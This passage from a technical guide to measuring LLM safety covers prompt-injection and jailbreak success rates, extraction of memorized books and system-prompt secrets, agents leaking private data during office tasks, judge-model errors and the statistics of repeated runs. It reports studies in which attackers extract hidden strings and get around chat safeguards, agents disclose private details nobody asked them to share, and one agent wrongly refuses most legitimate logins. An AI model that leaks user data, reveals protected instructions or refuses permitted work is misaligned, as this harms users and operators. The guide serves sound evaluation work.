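The choice of attack also affects results for Google's models. *AutoPI* cites Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the rate rose to 64%. The general attacker had evidently underused that technique, so even an adaptive test can underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

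None of the independent studies above tested attacks on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. *AutoPI* left out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much. An operator choosing between these models would need to run the same attacks on each, with the tools and safeguards of the intended product, and measure how often each completes ordinary tasks.

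## Data leakage: sampling, prompt length and model size

A successful injection often leaks private data, but a model can also leak data when nobody has attacked it. The leaked data may be text memorized in training, a secret in the system prompt, or private material in the current input or in an application the model can reach through tools. Temperature, prompt length and model size affect each kind of leak differently, so a test should report each kind separately.

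### How graders detect a leak

The simplest grader searches the output for an exact copy of the protected text. On a long passage it almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses a copy with one changed word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B, given the words just before a certain passage of *The Great Gatsby*, has a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text. Counting two slightly altered versions raises the chance to 35.8%, so an exact-match test would find fewer than half of these copies.

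A near-match grader accepts a limited number of changed, added or missing tokens. If the limit is too loose, the grader also counts stock phrases that any model could produce as leaked data. Running the same grader on text published after the model's training shows how often this happens.

To test whether a model leaks its system prompt or private input, evaluators can plant a marker there, such as a random string, and search the output for it. A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a chance match is practically impossible. The search still misses partial or paraphrased leaks, and a model may leak a meaningless string more or less often than a real password or medical record.

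Leak rates also depend on what the evaluator counts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports both the share of sensitive items that leak and the share of runs in which at least one leaks. If every run contains ten secrets and leaks one, the item rate is 10% and the run rate is 100%. Leak rates depend on which text the grader checks, too. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of multi-agent systems, GPT-4o leaked private data in its final output in 17.2% of runs and in internal messages in 76.8%.

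### Memorized text: model size, repetition and prefix length

The usual test for memorization gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the original text (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) ran this test on the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. It counted a passage as extracted if greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

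Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Passages were easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training data and when the model was given a longer prefix. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. These rates are far higher than the rate for ordinary training text because the sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. The same model memorized an estimated 1% or more of its whole training set.

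A longer prefix identifies the passage more precisely, but filler or unrelated conversation does not, so the effect of prefix length does not extend to long prompts in general. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) compared ten-turn conversations in which the model either kept or lost the earlier turns. Keeping them raised the amount of training data disclosed by about 0.02 items per turn for GPT-J-6B (0.2 per conversation) and lowered it by about 0.03 items per turn for Pythia-12B (0.3 per conversation).

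Newer models than GPT-Neo also memorize text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%. A problem counted only if the model reproduced both the problem and its reference solution in full. Popular benchmarks appear in many places online, so these rates probably overstate how much ordinary text the models memorized.

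### How many samples it takes to see a passage

Greedy decoding gives one yes-or-no answer per passage, but most chat products use sampling and let people ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore asked how many samples it takes for a passage to appear at least once with a given probability. Let q be the chance that one sample reproduces the whole suffix x₁, …, xₘ. It is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens:

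q = P(x₁ | prefix) · P(x₂ | prefix, x₁) · … · P(xₘ | prefix, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Solving the earlier at-least-once formula for the number of samples gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where p is the desired probability of seeing the passage at least once. If q is 0.1%, an even chance takes about 693 samples and a 90% chance takes about 2,300.

A single greedy run can miss a passage that sampling would find quickly. In one example from Pythia 12B, the correct token was the model's first choice at 49 of the suffix's 50 positions and its second choice at the other. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there, and the rest of its output diverged from the original. Each sample had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the full suffix, so four samples would have slightly better than even odds of reproducing it at least once.

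Temperature can raise or lower q. The table compares two hypothetical 50-token passages in which the correct token has one rival at each position. In the first, the correct token's score is 5 higher than its rival's at every position. In the second, it is 5 higher at 49 positions and 1 lower at the remaining one.

| Temperature | q if always ahead | q if behind once | Samples for an even chance if behind once |
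|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | Never appears |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 6 |
| 1 | 71.5% | 19.4% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 17.3% | 6.1% | 12 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 88 |

If the correct token is not the most likely one at a single position in a memorized text, some randomness is necessary to get past that position, but too much makes a wrong token likely at another. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes how, at a high temperature, a model would probably "randomly step off the path of the memorized output".

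Top-k sampling can also raise or lower q. If the discarded tokens held 1% of the probability at each of 50 positions, redistributing it among the remaining tokens would raise q by a factor of 1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.65. But if the correct token falls outside the top k at any position, q drops to zero.

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling and very many samples, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling, so the choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) also found that top-k sampling extracted significantly more email addresses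 than greedy decoding.

However, greedy decoding does not always understate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples per passage. A product that allows only a few attempts could therefore leak less than a greedy test suggests.

With open weights, one pass through the model gives the probability q of an exact copy without any sampling. Near copies are harder to measure because there are too many possible versions to check. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a 0.1% chance of any near copy takes about 100,000 samples per passage. They developed a search that needs less computation and gives a lower bound on this chance. In OLMo 2 32B, it found extractable near copies for 2.57% of Wikipedia passages, compared with 1.42% for exact copies. If a hosted model's token probabilities are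 unavailable, an evaluator has to sample even to measure exact copies.

### Books in open and hosted models

Average rates hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured q throughout 200 books for 14 models. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that lies within a 50-token suffix whose q is at or above each threshold, using 50-token prefixes:

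| Model | q of 1% or more | q of 10% or more | q of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two Llama models are nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the gap between them. A larger model also does not memorize more of every book. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, the share with a q of 50% or more was 0.26% in Pythia 12B and 0.12% in Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the models memorized little of most books, and only about 0.6% of random passages from the wider book collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B.

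Cooper and colleagues also varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens on a few books. Longer prefixes made more text extractable, but the gains shrank and large parts of some books never passed the 0.1% threshold. To check for false alarms, they ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

These models continue text and have no chat safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted chat models in August and September 2025, counting only near copies at least 100 words long. At most, they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

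The four figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two, chose different output settings for each model and mostly reported the best run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed the share recovered. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. Even that small share is about 3,200 words. All the runs used temperature 0, so they don't show how temperature affects leakage.

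### System prompts

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character string in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the string. It succeeded with 296 (86%) of the 346 models that could be tested.

That figure counts models that leaked at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The agent stopped testing a model after its first leak and spent more effort on those that had not leaked, so the results can't be used to determine which of the 296 leaks most readily. Serpa and colleagues also caution that a model that reveals a meaningless string might still protect a credit card number, and that the 50 models that did not leak could do so under other methods.

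Telling a model to keep its system prompt private helps only a little against direct attempts to extract it. In *Just Ask* (2026), a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by 6.0% across four frontier models, and wording that warned of specific attacks reduced it by 18.4%. Quality here means how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, so these percentages are not leak rates.

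Stronger wording can also make an indirect leak worse. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) trained a program to infer the digits of a secret number from patterns in a model's replies. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right. Depending on which of five confidentiality instructions the model received, the program got between 5.4% and 64.3% right for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 8.3% and 61.7% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got at least 65.6% right with every instruction. The more forceful instructions generally led to more leakage, apparently because trying to suppress the secret changed the replies in a recognisable way. The test used only ten secrets that the program had not seen in training, but the differences are large. An exact-match grader would miss this kind of leak, so an operator who strengthens the wording should test for both direct and indirect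 leaks.

The evidence on temperature is mixed. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found that sampling at temperature 1 instead of greedy decoding had little or no effect on prompt extraction from three older open models. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) varied temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.5 to 0.95 and concluded that more varied output leaks more information. The results are compatible because the later study measured how much information each query reveals, which can change even if an attacker eventually recovers most prompts at either setting. In the 2023 study, longer system prompts were only marginally harder to recover (r = −0.07), so length explained about 0.5% of the variation.

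### Private data in the input or behind tools

Agents can leak private data while doing exactly what the user asked. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 combinations of model and agent software 936 office tasks, such as sending a manager an update on a job candidate. The agents could read private details that the recipient should not see, but no task asked for them to be shared. These are some of the results:

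| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

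All the agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so unfinished work does not explain the low leak rates. Changing the software changed the leak rate by 11 percentage points for Opus 5 and 8 for GPT-6 Astra. Like the compliant replies in Larsen's tests, the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. Over five runs, Opus 5 with Claude Code leaked data at least once in 46.0% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 32.5% chance of a leak per run, that figure would have been 86%.

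The rates are probably much higher than in everyday work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenClaw, had already leaked something. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences, so a test that planted only card numbers would miss most of the leaks.

An agent can also have a low leak rate because it refuses too much. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents would enter login details on untrustworthy sites. When the user explicitly asked the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked details in 31.2% of cases and wrongly refused 6.6% of legitimate logins. When the agent had to decide for itself, leaks fell to 1.8%, but wrong refusals rose to 88.3%. If every case without a leak counts as a refusal, the agent became worse at telling untrustworthy sites from legitimate ones, with d′ falling from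 about 2.0 to 0.9.

The effect of system prompt wording depends on the model. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), agents working in a customer database showed almost no awareness of confidentiality until the system prompt told them to decline requests for sensitive data. The instruction helped less in multi-turn conversations, and less for open models. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) found leaks through tool calls in 60 of 120 sessions. Stricter policies steadily reduced leaks for DeepSeek models but not for Claude models. That difference could be chance, because each combination of model and policy had only six sessions.

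Longer conversations do not reliably protect a secret that the user mentioned earlier. In *PrivDrift* (2026), the share of dialogues that leaked such a secret in response to at least one of several probes ranged from 38.7% (DeepSeek-R1) to 54.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B). The number of topic changes before the probe made little difference, but these conversations were far shorter than the models' context windows. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tests inputs of up to 256K tokens and reports that longer inputs often increase privacy risks. However, its tasks include detecting and counting sensitive data, so a lower score can mean that the model overlooked private details rather than disclosed them.

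This kind of leakage does not rise or fall steadily with model size. In conversations between two agents, *Loose Lips* (2026) found average leak rates of 3.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, about 2% with 8 billion and 2.9% with 30 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had a leak rate of only 0.8%, but it also shared much less of the information the task required.

Temperature had little effect in two studies. *LeakDojo* (2026) found only small changes in the leakage of retrieved documents between temperatures of 0 and 1. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared software frameworks for teams of agents at four temperatures from 0 to 0.7. At every temperature, the leak rates of the high-leakage frameworks were at least 19.8 points above those of the others.

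### Combinations that still need testing

None of these studies varies reasoning effort when testing for memorized text or system prompt leaks. None compares system prompt leakage across sizes of one model family with a fixed number of attempts, or keeps the same secret in the system prompt while the conversation grows to 100K tokens or more. For private data, none gives a model the same secret and the same request with and without tools, which would be a useful experiment.

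How temperature affects the leakage of memorized text from current hosted models is also unknown. Most of these models no longer let users set the temperature, so outside evaluators can only run each prompt many times at the provider's default and report how often the text appears.

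## Graders, repeated runs and sample sizes

Running a prompt many times gives a rate, but that rate also depends on how the grader labels the replies and how many different prompts the test contains. Either can shift the result more than temperature usually does.

### Three kinds of grader

A keyword rule searches a reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts a reply without one as compliance. It always gives the same reply the same label, but it misses refusals that use unexpected wording. It can also mistake a helpful answer that opens with an apology for a refusal.

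A judge model reads the reply and labels it according to written instructions. It can recognise a refusal in any wording, but its labels depend on those instructions and may differ if it reads the same reply again.

For agents, a program can check the final state of the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports having booked a flight, where the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. An injection test can check in the same way whether the agent sent a forbidden email. These checks fail when their author did not foresee what the agent would do. In the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, according to Anthropic, correct work could fail because the tests looked for a file in a place that the instructions never mentioned. In a security test, a check that is too narrow can hide harm. A program that looks only at sent emails would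 miss private data that the agent posted on a website. (Roig's fabrication test also did without a judge, by comparing replies with a database.)

### One set of replies, three scores

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of grader matters. They sent 250 jailbreak prompts once each to seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and graded the replies in two ways. A rule counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The main judge, Phi-4 14B, labelled replies as harmful, partly harmful, refusing or confused. These are the attack success rates for five of the models:

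| Model | Keyword rule | Judge, harmful or partly harmful | Judge, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the least safe of the seven models by the rule, second safest by the main measure and safest when only fully harmful replies counted. The rule counted 102 successes against the model (40.8%), but at least 49 were refusals that it missed because they used curly apostrophes and its phrase list contained only straight ones. Without those 49, the rate would be 21.2%. The rule also counted many confused attempts to decode a scrambled request as successes. An evaluator who relied on the rule would have reported that Llama 3.1 was far less safe than Llama 3, a difference that almost disappears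 with the judge.

The judge's scores are also provisional because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated them against human labels. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the judge did. The judge graded only the first 500 characters of each reply, and for Phi-4 it was grading replies from its own model.

### How judge models go wrong

Rewording a grader's instructions can change the result as much as replacing the grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' replies to 400 harmful requests, using twelve versions of the instructions that all had the same definition of harm. The versions combined two structures (judging each reply claim by claim or as a whole) with two framings (an expert persona or neutral language), and each combination had three wordings.

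Rewording the instructions within a single combination changed DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate by 20.1 points, most of the 24.2-point swing mentioned earlier (from 13.3% to 37.5%). Averaged over the six models, the full swing was 13.4 points and the largest swing from rewording alone was 10.8 points. GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which were also the least stable prompts in Larsen's tests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Since copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, they could account for about four fifths of the variation in the overall average. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which wording is most accurate.

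A grader can also agree with another grader on most replies but miss every reply in which the model complied. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight graders labeled the same 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the replies but never used the "compliance" label, which the reference grader gave to 128 of them. Agreement was high only because most replies were clear refusals. For 900 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B, the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on which of the eight graders labeled them.

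The small judges mostly labelled compliant replies as evasive. Many of the attacks presented the request as fiction or history, and the instructions listed fiction as a sign of evasion. Bin Safi recommends printing how often each grader uses each label, which takes no extra work and makes it obvious when a grader never uses one. Even the reference judge probably counted too few compliant replies. On a sample of the Qwen replies, weighted to represent the full set, the judge found 16.5% compliance, compared with 27.1% for human reviewers.

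Other judges flag too many harmless replies as harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. On a balanced subset of the flagged replies, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The selection left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right, so this result does not mean that they perform at chance on ordinary test sets.

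False alarms matter most when an attack tries many variations and stops as soon as the judge counts one as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a hundred harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. Adding more judges didn't reliably help, because nearly all the judges were sometimes wrong about the same reply.

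Judges agree more often on clearer replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 417 of about 3,150 replies as unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 478, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Judges with similar totals can still disagree about which replies are unsafe.

### Correcting a judge's rate

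An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct the reported rate. Suppose the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is θ, the judge will on average report

r = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies (s) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (f), it will report a harmful rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. Most replies are harmless, so false alarms outnumber the harmful replies that the judge catches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use s and f to correct the reported rate and include the uncertainty in both in the margin of error. In one of their examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled replies to estimate s and f,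 however many replies the judge grades.

The correction works only if s and f are accurate for the replies being graded. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy varied with the attack and the target model, so error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a small remaining bias can create a false difference between two nearly equal models.

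### At least once, every time and on average

Monteuuis and colleagues, whose temperature results appeared earlier, proposed a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if all k evaluations give a harmful verdict. They applied it to four automated attacks on the same five models, using two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered attack success by 12 to 24 points across the eleven combinations they tried.

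Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate of one attack from 86% to 32%. The researchers attribute the drop entirely to randomness in the judge, because ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one when the judge ran at temperature 0. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. It also describes the 54-point change once as an increase in single-verdict success and once as a fall under the ten-verdict rule.

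Grading the same reply several times measures the judge's consistency. To measure how reliably the attack works, an evaluator has to collect a new reply for each try. If the tries are independent and each gets an unsafe reply with probability p, the earlier formula gives the probability of at least one unsafe reply in k tries, and the probability that all k replies are unsafe is pᵏ.

Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts always get an unsafe reply, 20 get one half the time and 70 never do. The expected results are:

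| Measure | One try | Five tries | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 20% | 20% | What share of replies is unsafe? |
| At least once | 20% | 29.4% | How many prompts work for an attacker who can retry? |
| Every time | 20% | 10.6% | How many prompts work reliably? |

Monteuuis and colleagues call single-try success rates inflated, which is fair if the extra successes are judge errors. But if the model does occasionally give unsafe replies, an attacker who can retry needs only one, so counting only attacks that succeed every time understates the risk.

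Benchmarks of agent ability use the same two measures, called pass@k (the agent succeeds at least once in k tries) and pass^k (it succeeds every time). Pass^k is the stricter measure of ability, since an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. For attacks, the at-least-once measure is the stricter test of the system, because a system that has to stay safe on every try fails if the attack works even once.

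### Why repeats cannot replace prompts

A measured rate is uncertain partly because the test contains only some of the possible prompts and partly because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For n independent prompts with k replies each,

variance of the mean = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / k) / n

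More repeats shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. In the example above, the between-prompt variance is 0.11 and the within-prompt variance is 0.05, which gives these margins of error:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Total replies | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±4.8 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±4.6 points |
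| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±9.3 points |

An evaluator who treated five replies to each of 200 prompts as 1,000 independent results would report a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, roughly half the correct margin.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similar pattern in real data from 16 models, 99 coding problems and five runs per problem. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The temperature was 0.3, and repeats would help more at a higher temperature or on a set with more borderline prompts. Two or three runs per prompt are still worthwhile, because a single run cannot show how much of the variance is within prompts. (Three runs were also usually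 enough to find a prompt's majority label in Larsen's tests.)

These margins apply to the rate on all prompts of the same kind. If an operator cares only about the 200 prompts in the test, the between-prompt term disappears, and five replies per prompt give a margin of about 1.4 points. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the terms "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for performance on similar questions. A report should specify which one its margin applies to.

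The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Bin Safi's 900 prompts, for example, combine 100 harmful requests with nine styles of attack, so they contain less information than 900 separate requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

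Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless temperature 0 is the setting under study. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. With one reply per question, the variance per question is 1/4 at both temperature 1 and temperature 0. Two thirds of the variance at temperature 1 is within questions, where repeated runs can reduce it, but at temperature 0 all of it is between questions, so repeated runs have no effect.

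These margins leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judges to grade 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average scores contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, while noise between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three sets of instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, with five sets of instructions and eight repeats, would cut it by only a further 5% at 120 times the original cost.

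### When a test finds no failures

A model can pass every trial and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when θ is 2.95%, so 100 trials without a failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 trials without a failure.

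Ten prompts with ten runs each are not 100 independent trials. If each prompt always gives the same outcome, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, a result of zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. Taken at face value, Llama 3.1 8B's zero compliant replies in 900 would rule out a rate above 0.33%, but the reference judge found 14.2%.

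### Comparing two settings on the same prompts

Suppose a model gives 12 unsafe replies to 200 prompts under the baseline and 20 under a new setting. The rates are 6% and 10%. If the two runs had used separate samples of prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) = 5.3 points

The difference would be 4 points plus or minus 5.3, which is consistent with no effect.

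Because both runs used the same prompts, the evaluator can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose 8 prompts fail under both settings, 4 fail only under the baseline and 12 fail only under the new setting. Only the 16 prompts whose outcomes differ, called discordant prompts, provide evidence about which setting is worse. If the setting made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail under either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08 in the exact version of McNemar's test).

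The result suggests that the new setting is worse but leaves reasonable doubt. An approximate paired confidence interval, with a margin of 3.9 points, would just exclude zero, but the exact test is more reliable because only 16 prompts had different outcomes under the two settings.

The same totals can lead to a different conclusion. If 8 prompts failed only under the new setting and none failed only under the baseline, p would be about 0.008. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so a report should also include the discordant counts.

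An evaluator can also estimate in advance how many prompts a comparison needs. With one reply per prompt, Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level comes to

n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two outcomes on the same prompt. With the 4 and 12 discordant prompts above, V is about 0.078, so detecting a 4-point difference takes about 385 prompts. With separate samples, it would take about 720 per setting. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when developing an agent, because early changes often have large effects. A set that small would miss a difference of 4 points most of the time.

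### Testing several settings at once

Changing one setting at a time cannot show whether two settings affect each other, which is why Prasad and Pal used a factorial design for quantization and temperature. In this invented example of the same design, an evaluator varies the input length and adds a safety instruction to the system prompt:

| Input | Unsafe replies without the instruction | Unsafe replies with the instruction |
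|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 4% |
| Long | 14% | 12% |

Compared with a short input without the instruction, a longer input raises the rate by 4 points and adding the instruction lowers it by 6. If these effects added up, the rate with both changes would be 8%, but it is 12%. The instruction lowers the rate by only 2 points on long inputs, so its effect depends on input length, which is called an interaction.

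Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. The average effect of the instruction is the mean of two differences across the four cells. The interaction is one of those differences minus the other, so its standard error is twice as large. With 200 separate prompts in each cell, the 4-point interaction above would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five settings with three values each make 243. Messing recommends a small pilot that tests combinations of the settings likely to vary in practice, followed by a larger test of the settings that matter most.

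Testing more combinations also raises the chance of a false finding. Niloy and Rahaman compared all 21 pairs of their seven models and found 14 significant differences at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. If all the models were equally safe, about one pair would still look different by chance, on average. They found far more than that, so some of the differences are probably real, but the weaker ones may not be.

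The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 21, which gives 0.24%. Mistral 7B's differences from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B would remain significant, since both have p-values below 0.1%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/21, the next with 5%/20, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, which suits an exploratory sweep. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, combines corrections for multiple tests with paired and clustered comparisons.

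Readers cannot correct for choices that a report leaves out. Niloy and Rahaman disclose that they decided, after seeing the judge's results, to count partly harmful replies. An evaluator who tried all twelve judge wordings on DeepSeek V3 could publish only the rate they preferred. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the judge, its instructions and the definition of success before seeing any results, and storing those choices with the run.

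## Serving differences and how to record a run

Even if an evaluator fixes the judge, its instructions and the definition of success in advance, a rerun at temperature 0 can produce different replies to the same prompts. Some of the variation comes from the server's arithmetic, and some from changes the provider makes while keeping the same model name.

### Why temperature 0 can give different text

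Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model computes its scores from long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the results. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and how the software splits the sums depends partly on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

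Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that results from nearly all hosted models vary mainly because the load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The lab rejected the common explanation that the main cause is the GPU finishing its parallel work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also states that a model can give exactly repeatable results for a fixed batch but different results when the request lands in another batch.

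Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the highest-scoring token, so a small change in the scores alters the text only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Many servers use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which scores between 8 and 16 must be multiples of 0.0625. Suppose "refuse" scores 12.0625 and "comply" scores 12 when the server processes a request alone, and rounding swaps the two scores in a batch of 32. At temperature 0, the model then refuses every time the request runs alone and complies every time it runs in the batch. At temperature 1, the same swap would only raise the chance of complying from 48.4% to 51.6%.

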